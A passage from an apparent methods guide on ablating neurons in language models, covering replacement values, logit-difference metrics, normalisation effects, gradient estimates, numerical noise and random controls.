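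The ranking of the methods was different in RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, where zeroing 90% of the neurons left an accuracy of 11.2%, against 6.4% for peak ablation. Resampling did poorly partly because it drew its values from random tokens, which are nothing like the text the models had to predict. The researchers avoided MLP neurons because the MLP activation function treats positive and negative values differently. In an MLP where most neurons rest near zero, peak ablation would be nearly the same as zeroing.

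Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that harms the model least. They start from the average and adjust it by gradient descent until the ablated model's predictions are as close as possible to the original ones. This measures how well the model could do if the component were stuck at one value. Any other constant removes as much information about the prompt, so any extra damage it causes must come from spoofing. The same holds for a value drawn at random from other prompts, because the average damage over many constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

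They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about milk and silencing one attention head or whole MLP block at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as averaging and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from zeroing these components could therefore be avoided with a better replacement value.

Their measure of damage covers the whole vocabulary. A constant that keeps the overall predictions close to the original may still change the gap between two particular names, so a study of the gap would have to fit the constant to the gap. If the gap changes linearly with the activation, and the slope is unrelated to the activation's size, the average activation is the constant that gives the smallest squared change. This is roughly true for a neuron in the last layers, whose influence is mostly direct.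 For a single neuron elsewhere, one can find the constant without gradient descent by running the model at about 20 values across the neuron's normal range.

The optimal constant can still be a value the neuron never takes, and it depends on the prompts used to find it. Using it also hides any contribution that is the same on every prompt. If a neuron's activation is always 2.5, its optimal constant is 2.5, and the measured damage is zero even if the model can't answer without the neuron.

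### Twelve neurons and ten capital cities

Yavuz's first study found neurons of this kind. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten questions about capital cities, each preceded by three worked examples and offering two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The gap was the difference between the logits of the two option letters. Yavuz estimated the effect of every neuron in layers 14 and 21 by multiplying its activation by the slope of the gap, then zeroed each neuron in turn to measure its real effect. The group of 12 consisted of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Yavuz replaced activations only at the last token of the prompt.

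| Intervention | Fall in the gap, as a share of the clean gap |
|---|---|
| 12 selected neurons: zero | 27% |
| 12 selected neurons: value from a question with the same right letter | 0% |
| 12 selected neurons: value from a question with the other right letter | −1% |
| 12 selected neurons: average over other capital questions | 0% |
| 12 random neurons: zero | 0% |

The activations hardly changed from question to question. The median activation had a size of 2.53, and the median distance from a neuron's average on the other questions was 0.12, so activations were typically about 20 times as far from zero as from that average. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for its usual confidence, but there is no evidence that they carried information about Paris.

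The group of neurons had passed every usual check before their activations were replaced with ones from other questions. Zeroing random neurons did not change the logit difference, which shows that the selected neurons have an unusually large effect on it. But they would pass this check whether they contributed a large constant or a large signal that varies with the question.

The effects were also almost perfectly additive. Yavuz zeroed each of the 4,096 possible subsets of the 12 neurons, and the sum of the single-neuron effects explained 99% of the variation. Additivity means that zeroing a neuron changes the gap by the same amount whichever other neurons are zeroed, but that amount could still depend on the city.

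A constant signal is the same on every question, so removing it should have much the same effect on every question. This could explain the transfer Yavuz found, which had looked like the strongest evidence. When Yavuz reworded the questions, the subsets kept almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. On ten new questions, zeroing the group lowered the gap by 24%. Neurons specific to Paris would have transferred to the rewordings but not to the new cities.

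Later layers probably use the constant either to convert the model's stored information into a letter or to answer in this format at all, though the experiment doesn't show which. The constant is unlikely to simply add a fixed amount to the logit of "A", since that would help in one order of the options and hurt in the other. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions in both orders.

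The result also depends on the choice of reference questions. Values from prompts unrelated to capitals, or from prompts that don't ask for a letter, might well have lowered the gap. In the paper's second study, which used questions that take two steps to answer, values from other questions did lower it.

### How often zero and the average disagree

Several comparisons found close agreement, though some of it was inevitable. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each phenomenon, they silenced the 1% of units that responded most to the difference between the two sentences. These units were coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. They measured accuracy, meaning how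 often the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

In five of the models, the accuracy drops from replacing activations with zero correlated with the drops from replacing them with their average at 0.988 to 0.999 across the phenomena. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. Average activations in those five models were around 0.0001 or less, so both methods inserted almost the same number. GPT-2's averages were often clearly different from zero.

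The choice of replacement also affected the comparison with random units. Across all seven models, silencing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points with zeroing and 7.88 with averaging. Silencing random units lowered it by 1.68 points with zeroing and 5.82 with averaging. The gap between selected and random units therefore shrank from 5.9 points to 2.1.

Li and Subramani compared zeroing with averaging on MLP neurons. For six tasks and five models, they identified the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples and silenced them on that task and on the other five. They took the averages over altered prompts with a different right answer. The accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they had selected the neurons, and of 0.91 to 0.98 for neurons that recurred more often.

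Replacing activations with their average instead of zero made the neurons look more specific to their task. With zeros, silencing a task's own neurons caused a drop 29.4 points larger than silencing another task's neurons. With averages, the difference was 36.1 points. Under the other method of selecting neurons, it rose from 26.8 to 30.7 points. This is likely because the averages came from the task under test, so silencing another task's neurons kept them at their usual level for that task and did less damage.

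These groups contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, and accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. The agreement between replacement methods is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on the logit difference when only a dozen neurons are silenced. The same caveat applies to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which silenced the top 0.1% of neurons for each of four domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Zeroing, averaging and patching all did more damage within the neurons' own domain than outside it. For attention heads, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on a set of school maths problems by 40.6 points, and replacing their outputs with averages lowered it by 36.3.

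*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) silenced neurons in reward models, which score other models' replies. It reports that zeroing and averaging disagreed, and it favours zeroing because averaging gave more variable results. But stable results can still mislead. In the capital-city study, zeroing had almost the same effect on every question because the neurons did the same thing on every question.

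### Which token positions to silence

A neuron has a separate activation at every token of the prompt. It contributes directly to the gap only at the last token, where the model produces the logits. At earlier tokens, it can affect the gap only if attention heads carry its effect forward. In the milk sentence, a neuron that helps detect the repeated name might be active at the second "John" and inactive at "to". Silencing it only at "to" would not change the gap. Yavuz lists this as a limitation of working only at the last token.

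Silencing the neuron at every position captures its whole role in the prompt, but the special token that many models place at the start of every text should be an exception. Li and Janson leave activations there unchanged because they are identical on all prompts and attention heads may attend to that token when nothing else is relevant. Zeroing these activations could disrupt many heads without removing any information about the prompt.

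Averages should also be specific to a position. A neuron's usual activation at a name may be very different from its activation at "to", and an average over the whole sentence would represent neither well. Averaging by position is easy when all prompts have the same length and structure. When lengths differ, the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. If only one prompt has a twentieth token, the average there is that prompt's own activation, so silencing the neuron there has no effect on that prompt. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards. Another solution is to count positions backwards from the last token, since the logit difference is measured there.

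### Which replacement to report

To support a claim that neurons carry information about a particular question, the main result should be the effect of replacing each neuron's activation with its average at the same position across other prompts from the same task. If the activations fall into separate clusters, resampling from those prompts is better, because the average may lie between the clusters. The effect of zeroing should be reported alongside the main result. A large effect from zeroing and almost none from averaging suggests that the neurons carry a signal that is constant across prompts, as in the capital-city study.

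Zeroing can also understate a neuron's effect. If the neuron from the start of this section had an activation of 0.1 on some prompt, zeroing it would lower the gap by only 0.03, while replacing its activation with its average of 2.4 would raise the gap by 0.69. The neuron matters on this prompt because it is nearly off, and zeroing alone would not show that.

Other claims need other replacements. Zeroing is enough to show that the model depends on a neuron's output in some way. Showing that the neuron distinguishes Mary from John requires patching in its activation from a prompt where John is the right answer, and the resulting change in logit difference should not be reported as the effect of removing the neuron. Optimal ablation suits the claim that no constant would work as well as the neuron's actual activations. Peak ablation is a useful extra check for neurons with a clear resting level.

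Whichever replacement is used, the result is hard to interpret without knowing the reference prompts and the token positions. Random controls need the same replacement as the neurons under test, because the damage from silencing random units in Kryvosheieva and colleagues' experiment more than tripled when they used averages instead of zeros.

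## Computing the change in the gap

The effect of silencing is the difference between two gaps, Δ = m0 − m. Many papers then divide Δ by another quantity, and the meaning of the result depends on that quantity.

### Raw, relative and normalised effects

The undivided difference is called the raw effect. It is a change in log odds, so an effect of 1.0 divides the odds in Mary's favour by about 2.7, whether the gap falls from 4 to 3 or from 1 to 0.

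The relative effect is the raw effect as a share of the clean gap:

Δ / m0 = 1 − m / m0

The relative effect is 0 if silencing changes nothing, 1 if the two answers end up tied, and above 1 if the preference reverses. Makelov and colleagues call it the "fractional logit difference decrease". It only makes sense when the clean gap is positive. If the model already prefers John, with a gap of −2, and silencing moves the gap to −3, the raw effect is 1.0 but the relative effect is −0.5, which looks like an improvement for Mary.

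The normalised effect needs a second prompt, such as the one in which Mary gives the milk. Researchers call it the corrupted prompt. If mc is the gap on that prompt, still computed as Mary minus John, the normalised effect is

(m0 − m) / (m0 − mc)

A value of 1 means that the intervention moved the gap all the way to its value on the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda instead run the corrupted prompt, restore one component's clean activation and compute (m − mc) / (m0 − mc), so their score rises as the gap returns toward its clean value.

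Suppose the clean gap is 4, the corrupted gap is −4 and silencing reduces the clean gap to 2. The raw effect is 2, the relative effect is 0.5 and the normalised effect is 0.25. If the corrupted prompt had used three unrelated names and had a gap of 0, the normalised effect would have been 0.5, even though the silenced run was the same.

Some papers report the share of the gap that remains, m / m0, which is 1 minus the relative effect. Wang and colleagues found that 26 attention heads retained 87% of the gap, so the relative effect of knocking out the other heads was 0.13.

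| Measure | Formula | Value of 0 | Value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | m0 − m | No change | Odds divided by 2.7 |
| Relative effect | (m0 − m) / m0 | No change | Tie |
| Normalised effect | (m0 − m) / (m0 − mc) | No change | Same gap as the corrupted prompt |
| Share remaining | m / m0 | Tie | No change |

None of these measures has to stay between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a normalised version of the share of the gap remaining when only a chosen set of features (not neurons) is left in the model. The score was 0.20 for one type of ambiguous sentence and 3.48 for another. The score of 3.48 probably means that the removed features had been reducing the gap.

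The raw effect is usually best for comparing prompts within one model. A component can easily add a fixed amount to the gap but, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, can't easily multiply it by 1.5. A neuron that always adds 1.0 has the same raw effect on every prompt, but its relative effect is 0.25 on one prompt and 5 on another.

The relative effect is better for comparing models. If one model's logits are all twice as large as another's, its raw effects are also twice as large, but the relative effects are equal. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logic problems in models with up to 27 billion parameters, rescales the logit difference so that a stronger effect is closer to 1. Most whole MLP blocks scored below 0.1 in Gemma-2-9B, so the researchers concentrated on attention heads.

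Comparing results across papers is harder. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. When they retested Wang and colleagues' heads, the share of the gap that remained was lower if they silenced the other components at every token position, and lower still if they replaced those components' outputs with values from other prompts instead of averages. Dividing by the clean gap doesn't remove these differences. If a paper also gives the clean gap, as *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) does for GPT-2 small, readers can convert its scores back into logits.

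### Which of the two logits moved

With z′ again for the logits after silencing, the raw effect splits exactly into the fall of the preferred answer and the rise of its competitor:

Δ = (zA − z′A) + (z′B − zB)

In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Copying the activations of selected neurons from a similar prompt about San Francisco raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and left that of "Austin" almost unchanged, so nearly all of the change in the gap came from the increase for "Sacramento".

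The split alone can't show whether silencing affected these two answers in particular. In the table below, three interventions each reduce the gap between Mary and John from 2.0 to 1.0.

| Token | Clean | Mary falls | John rises | All logits halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| John | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| the | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| zebra | −6.0 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
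| Gap, Mary − John | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap, the − zebra | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

In the last column, the model's predictions have become less confident overall. The gap between "the" and "zebra" shows this because it has nothing to do with who receives the milk. Checking a few such control gaps requires no extra runs, since every run produces all the logits. Raw logits have an arbitrary baseline, so one should subtract the average logit of the whole vocabulary from each, or use log-probabilities, before interpreting the two parts separately.

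Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in experiments that start from a corrupted prompt, general damage can even look like recovery. Suppose the clean gap is 4 and the corrupted gap is −4. An intervention that halves the differences between all logits moves the corrupted gap to −2, which scores 0.25 on Zhang and Nanda's scale. One that removes the model's preference moves the gap to 0 and scores 0.5, even though neither intervention has restored any information about Mary.

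*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking a few neurons can make a model's language ability collapse, and that numerical precision does not explain the collapse. Removing the model's normalisation layers one at a time did not prevent it. Masking such neurons would probably change almost any gap. Li and Subramani found a milder form of this problem with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, whose effect was mostly not specific to the task they were selected for. Silencing the components that one method had selected for a task lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 points more than silencing those selected for other tasks. With a second selection method, the difference was 5.4 points.

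### Averaging over prompts

Suppose four prompts have clean gaps of 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 0.2, and silencing a neuron lowers each gap by 1.0.

| Clean gap | Gap after silencing | Raw effect | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 5.00 |

The mean clean gap is 2.3 and the mean effect is 1.0, so the ratio of the means is 0.43. The mean of the four relative effects is 1.52. Silencing flips only one of the four answers, although the 1.52 alone might suggest that it usually reverses the model's preference. The median relative effect, 0.42, is much less sensitive to the near-tie.

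Wang and colleagues' 87% is a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, they got substantially higher values for the same heads. A few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because their clean gaps were close to zero. These outliers made the remaining gap look larger, whereas those in the example above make the effect look larger, so the direction of the error isn't predictable.

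The average relative effect is also a poor guide to how many answers flip. Makelov and colleagues replaced the part of GPT-2 small's residual stream that lay along one direction, which changed many coordinates at once. The average relative effect was 111.5%, but the model switched to the other name in only 45.1% of cases. Another of their interventions had an average relative effect of 46.7% and switched the model's answer in 4.2% of cases.

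Averaging can hide effects as well as exaggerate them. A neuron that promotes whichever name comes first, like one that promotes the letter A, could have effects of 1.0, 1.0, −1.0 and −1.0 on four prompts, with a mean of zero. The mean absolute effect is 1.0, which reflects the size of these effects, but random noise also makes this number positive. It is therefore better to report both means, along with the number of prompts on which the gap fell. Sorting these four prompts by word order would separate the positive effects from the negative ones.

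### Neurons that change only the scale

The contribution formula left out the last step before the logits, in which the model rescales the residual stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, σ. Llama models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average. In both cases, apart from fixed weights and a constant offset that some models add, the gap is

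m = x·(uA − uB) / σ

A neuron can change the gap by moving x towards one of the answers, or by making x longer, which increases σ.

Suppose that without a certain neuron the residual stream has a length of 100 and the gap is 4. The neuron adds a vector of length 75, at right angles to the stream and to the output direction of every token. By Pythagoras the new length is √(100² + 75²) = 125, so σ grows by a factor of 1.25 and the clean gap is 4 / 1.25 = 3.2. Silencing the neuron raises the gap to 4, an effect of −0.8. The neuron doesn't push towards either name, but its effect has the same sign as that of a neuron that promotes John. On a prompt where John led by 4, it would have reduced John's lead to 3.2, since it can shrink a lead but can't reverse it.

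The relative effect is −0.25 for every pair of tokens, which is how such neurons can be identified. They are an exception to Heimersheim and Nanda's rule that components add to the gap and rarely multiply it.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that real models have neurons much like this. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer with large output vectors that hardly affected any token's logit directly. They named these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons write almost entirely into a small set of directions that the output step shrinks to almost nothing, about a dozen of the 768 in GPT-2 small.

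To test how the neurons work, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, its prediction error, over 25,600 tokens of web text. They repeated the calculation with σ frozen at its clean value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing σ made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. The researchers found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, and silencing them rarely changed the most likely token. They measured loss and entropy rather than the gap between two answers, but a change in σ rescales all gaps together.

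When a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, GPT-2 small became very sure of what came next. Keeping one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation on the first passage lowered the entropy by up to 70% more, which shows that the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. Prompts with several worked examples also repeat a pattern, so neurons of this kind may well be active on them.

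Later work supports this account. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, retrained GPT-2 models with a fixed number in place of σ. Averaging any of the three strongest such neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The retraining itself may explain part of this difference, because the effect also weakened in a model they retrained with LayerNorm. *INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that averaging the top 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of a model's answers, while averaging 50 random neurons from the same layer left it almost unchanged.

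Finding entropy neurons may require a different search in each model. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output vectors than other neurons, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after instruction tuning and found mostly the same entropy neurons in both, which suggests that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. But that search covered only neurons with large output vectors, so it would have missed any like those in Llama-3-8B.

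The two kinds of change can be separated exactly. Write n for x·(uA − uB) on the clean run, and n′ and σ′ for the values after silencing. Then

Δ = (n − n′) / σ + n′ × (1/σ − 1/σ′)

The first term is the shift between the two answers at the clean scale, and the second is the effect of the new scale. For the neuron in the example, the first term is 0 and the second is −0.8.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. These neurons do change the gap at a fixed scale, though for a reason unrelated to the prompt. If a neuron adds 0.1 times the log frequency to each token's logit, and Mary is ten times as common as the competitor, the neuron widens the gap by 0.1 × log(10) = 0.23. If the two were equally common, it would not change the gap.

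### Direct and total effects

The total effect is the Δ from a full run with the neuron silenced, including the responses of later layers. The direct effect is the Δ from replacing only the neuron's own term in the final residual stream and recomputing the gap, with all later components kept at their clean outputs. If the direct effect is 0.3 and the total effect is 1.2, the other 0.9 passes through later layers. The total can also be smaller than the direct effect, because later components sometimes compensate for part of the neuron's lost contribution.

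Even together, the two numbers leave some questions unanswered. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast a component that works only through a later one with a component that affects the output directly while a later one boosts or cancels its signal. Both can have the same total effect. Path patching can distinguish them because it changes the component's output only in the input to one chosen later component.

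A common shortcut for computing the direct effect is to apply the contribution formula with the clean value of σ. Baroni and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token. On average, the shortcut differed from the true direct effect by 49% of that effect's size. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The error should usually be smaller for a gap than for a single logit, because rescaling changes a number in proportion to its size and most gaps of interest are smaller than the logits. But if a neuron affects the gap mainly by changing σ, the shortcut misses nearly all of the direct effect.

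These papers also use "direct" in different senses. Baroni and colleagues include the change in σ in the direct effect, while Stolfo and colleagues exclude it. *A Implies B* treats the prompt as the cause, so any effect that passes through a component is indirect, even if the component writes straight to the output.

### Estimating thousands of effects at once

Silencing each of GPT-2 small's 37,000 or so neurons separately takes as many runs for every prompt. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. A gradient gives an estimate for every neuron from one run forward through the model and one backward. For setting a neuron's activation a to zero, the estimate is

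Δ ≈ a × ∂m/∂a

Here ∂m/∂a is the slope of the gap, or how fast it changes as the activation moves slightly away from its clean value. For a replacement value v, the first factor becomes a − v. The slope includes every route through the later layers, so the product estimates the total effect.

The estimate is exact only if the slope is constant from a to the replacement. Suppose the gap is 2 × tanh(a), which rises steeply near zero and levels off at 2. At an activation of 3, the slope is only 0.02, so the estimated drop from setting the activation to zero is 0.06, while the true drop is 1.99. A gradient-based search would therefore discard this neuron even though it is responsible for the whole gap.

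The estimate can also overstate the effect. For the neuron that reduced a gap of 4 to 3.2, the estimate is −1.15 and the true effect is −0.8, because the neuron affects σ most when it is already active. Baroni and colleagues tested whether normalisation was the main source of such errors, as many researchers suspected, by patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small on 480 sentences like the one about milk. The estimates were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, so other nonlinear steps must cause much of the error.

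Adding up the estimates for a group of neurons introduces another error, because each estimate is calculated as if all the other neurons kept their clean values. In the Dallas experiment, the gap between Sacramento and Austin started at −6.15. The estimates for the selected neurons predicted a rise of 7.70, which was 35% more than the actual rise of 5.71. In further tests on the same model, the predictions were close for small groups and too high for large ones.

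One remedy is to average the slope at several points between the clean activation and the replacement. For a single neuron, the resulting estimate approaches the true effect as the number of points grows. In the tanh example, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 0.66, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct 1.99. EAP-IG, one of the two methods that Li and Subramani used, applies a similar idea to whole prompts, averaging gradients over steps between a corrupted prompt and the clean one. The other, RelP, replaces the gradient with a signal propagated back through the layers by different rules.

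The two methods often identified different components as important. Their scores for attention heads and MLP blocks on the same example had an average rank correlation of 0.36. The sets of neurons they selected for the same task had an overlap of 0.16, on a scale from 0 (no neurons in common) to 1 (identical sets). For heads and MLP blocks, the overlap was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the sets EAP-IG selected for two different tasks.

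Gradients are therefore useful for choosing a shortlist of neurons, but the reported effects should be measured by silencing those neurons, as in Yavuz's capital-city study. When silencing every neuron would take too long, silencing a random sample of those not on the shortlist gives a rough estimate of how many important neurons the shortlist omits.

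## Deciding whether a change is large or negligible

No fixed cut-off separates a large change in the gap from a negligible one, because the size of the gap varies too much between models. In the six medical models that Shreyas and colleagues tested, the average clean gap ranged from about 5 logits to about 28, so if silencing a group of neurons lowered the gap by 0.5, that would be about 10% of the gap in one model and 2% in another. Whether a change is large also depends on how much rounding alone moves the gap, how much silencing other neurons moves it, and how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt.

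### The odds and the clean gap

It is easiest to start with the odds, because a given change in the logit difference always multiplies or divides them by the same factor. The last two columns give the probability of answer A if A and B were the only possible answers.

| Fall in the gap | Odds divided by | Probability of A, clean gap of 1 | Probability of A, clean gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
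| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

For very small changes there is a shortcut: a change of 0.02 logits alters the odds by about 2%.

The clean gap is how far the logit difference must fall before the model's preference flips from A to B. A fall of 1 produces a tie if the clean gap is 1, but leaves A far ahead if the clean gap is 4. This matters most when the model always takes the most likely token, because the choice between A and B then stays the same until the gap crosses zero. If the model instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, any change in the odds alters how often each answer appears. Yavuz recommends reporting the clean gap with every result on a group of neurons, since it affects how many neurons seem necessary to change the answer.

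### Rounding and the noise floor

Many researchers run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory. It has only 128 values between any power of two and the next, so a logit between 16 and 32 can only change in steps of 16/128, or 0.125. The steps are 0.0625 between 8 and 16, and 0.25 between 32 and 64.

If silencing a neuron lowers Mary's logit from 20.07 to 20.06, bfloat16 rounds the two values to 20.125 and 20.000, so a real change of 0.01 looks like 0.125. If the logit falls from 20.05 to 19.95, both values round to 20.000 and a real change of 0.1 disappears. The effect on the gap is calculated from four logits, each of which can be off by half a step, so for logits of this size the final rounding alone can produce an error of up to 0.25. The earlier layers also round their results.

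One way to measure the noise floor is to repeat a run with a different number of prompts per batch. This can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. In a study of two-step questions, Yavuz remeasured 30 interventions per question this way and found that the largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Every batch included an unmodified run as the baseline for the other runs in that batch. Exact ties were frequent, and Yavuz did not count them as flips.

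The simplest way to reduce rounding error is to use float32, a 32-bit format whose steps are about 65,000 times finer than bfloat16's. Yavuz reran the capital-city study in float32 because bfloat16 was too coarse for the effects of single neurons. Averaging over prompts also helps, since rounding pushes some measurements up and others down. With 500 prompts and steps of 0.125, the rounding error in the average effect would typically be around 0.003. An average effect can therefore be meaningful even when it is much smaller than one bfloat16 step.

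### Matched random controls

An effect above the noise floor is real, but silencing almost any neurons might have produced it. A matched random control checks for this by silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers.

A single random control is rarely enough to judge whether a change is large. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports that removing 140 selected channels from image models weakened their response to an optical illusion by 43.8%. Removing 140 random channels, repeated with 500 different draws, weakened the response by 4.7% on average. The middle 95% of those draws ranged from a 28% reduction to a 21% increase, so a single draw could have given either result. Only about 1 draw in 125 weakened the response as much as removing the selected channels did.

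That share is the basis of a p-value, the probability of doing at least this well by chance. If k of B random draws match or beat the selected neurons,

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With 20 draws, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. With 1,000 it can reach 0.001.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared five selected attention heads in GPT-2 small with 1,000 random draws of five heads, on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text. Zeroing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. No draw of either kind had an average as high as 0.412. These controls took little extra computation because Huang had already measured the effect of zeroing each of the model's 144 heads separately and only had to average those effects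 five at a time. The same method works for neurons, but it gives the average effect of silencing them one by one, not the effect of silencing them together.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) zeroed groups of MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on program code. Each group was the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to a Python construct, such as a "for" loop. Wilam compared the resulting rise in the model's prediction error with the rise from zeroing random sets of the same size. A few random sets happened to include neurons that the model relies on heavily, and these sets raised the error far more than the rest. The standard deviation of the random results kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it couldn't serve as a unit for measuring the effect. Ranking the selected set among the random ones, as the formula above does, avoids this problem.

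Testing many groups requires drawing more random sets. Wilam tested 16 constructs and applied Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of 16 p-values with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15 and so on, stopping at the first failure. With 320 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/321, just below 0.05/16. With fewer than 319, no construct could have passed, however much damage silencing its neurons did. At the end of pretraining, 8 of the 16 passed. Testing all 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 small layer individually this way would take more than 61,000 draws, so there is good reason to test a shortlist or a group instead.

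### What the control should match

A random control set should at minimum have the same number of neurons as the set under test, because silencing more neurons usually does more damage. Matching by layer also matters, because a neuron near the output mostly acts on the logits directly, while an early one acts through many later components. Random draws should exclude the neurons under test, as Huang's layer-matched draws did, because otherwise those neurons can end up in their own control set.

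Activation size is easier to overlook when choosing control neurons. In the capital-city study, the selected neurons had a median activation of about 2.5. If most other neurons in the layer are near zero on the same prompt, zeroing them changes almost nothing, and any strongly active group will have a larger effect. Yavuz therefore added a control group of neurons with high activations but low estimated effects on the gap. Since a neuron writes a × w to the residual stream, the best quantity to match is the length of that product, or of (a − v) × w when the activation is replaced with v instead of zero.

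*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a whole block of an image classifier with a disturbance of equal size, such as shuffling the block's output. In the first layer of one classifier, shuffling the output lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while removing the block lowered it by only 1.4. A large disturbance can reduce accuracy regardless of what information it removes.

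Comparing the selected neurons with equally active ones is a narrower test than comparing them with random neurons from the same layer. If silencing the selected neurons changes the logit difference more than silencing random ones, but no more than silencing equally active ones, the model does depend on them, but perhaps only because they are highly active.

Choosing neurons for their large measured effects also makes those effects look larger than they are. Suppose none of the 3,072 neurons in a layer has any real effect, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The largest measured effect would still be about 0.35 logits. Researchers should therefore choose neurons on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Huang did this with 100 prompts for each step, and the 144 heads ranked almost identically on the two sets, with a correlation of 0.97.

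### Spread across prompts

An average effect is hard to judge without its spread across prompts. To put an interval around the average, compute Δ for each prompt and take the standard deviation s of those effects. With n prompts, the 95% interval is roughly

mean Δ ± 2s / √n

Pairing each silenced run with a clean run on the same prompt makes the interval for the average effect much narrower. Suppose the gaps of 100 prompts have a standard deviation of 3, because some questions are much easier than others, while the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. The paired interval for an average effect of 0.2 is 0.1 to 0.3. If we treated the clean and silenced gaps as two unrelated groups, the variation between questions would widen the interval to about −0.65 to 1.05, and we could not distinguish the effect from zero.

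When a few prompts have extreme effects, a bootstrap is safer than the formula. It draws n prompts at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and computes their average effect. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages is the interval. If some prompts are rewordings of the same question, the bootstrap should draw whole questions, each with all its rewordings. Five rewordings of one question provide less evidence than five different questions, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

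Confidence intervals narrow as prompts are added, so with enough prompts almost any non-zero effect becomes statistically significant. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, nearly every block differed significantly from its control in the log-probability of the right class, but by at most about 0.1. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), suppressing 7 to 9 neurons linked to false answers in language models had a statistically significant effect, which suppressing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce, but accuracy changed by only 2.4 points on one set of questions and 0.9 on another.

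Some papers report a standardised effect, usually Cohen's d. It divides the difference between two average effects by their typical standard deviation:

d = (mean effect of selected neurons − mean effect of random neurons) / pooled standard deviation

Unlike a p-value, d does not become more extreme just because there are more prompts. But d can be large either because the effect is large or because the effect hardly varies across prompts. The medical study has examples of both.

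### The medical question study

Shreyas and colleagues looked for the neurons that medical models rely on to answer exam questions. They studied four general-purpose models and six with further medical training, all with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters.

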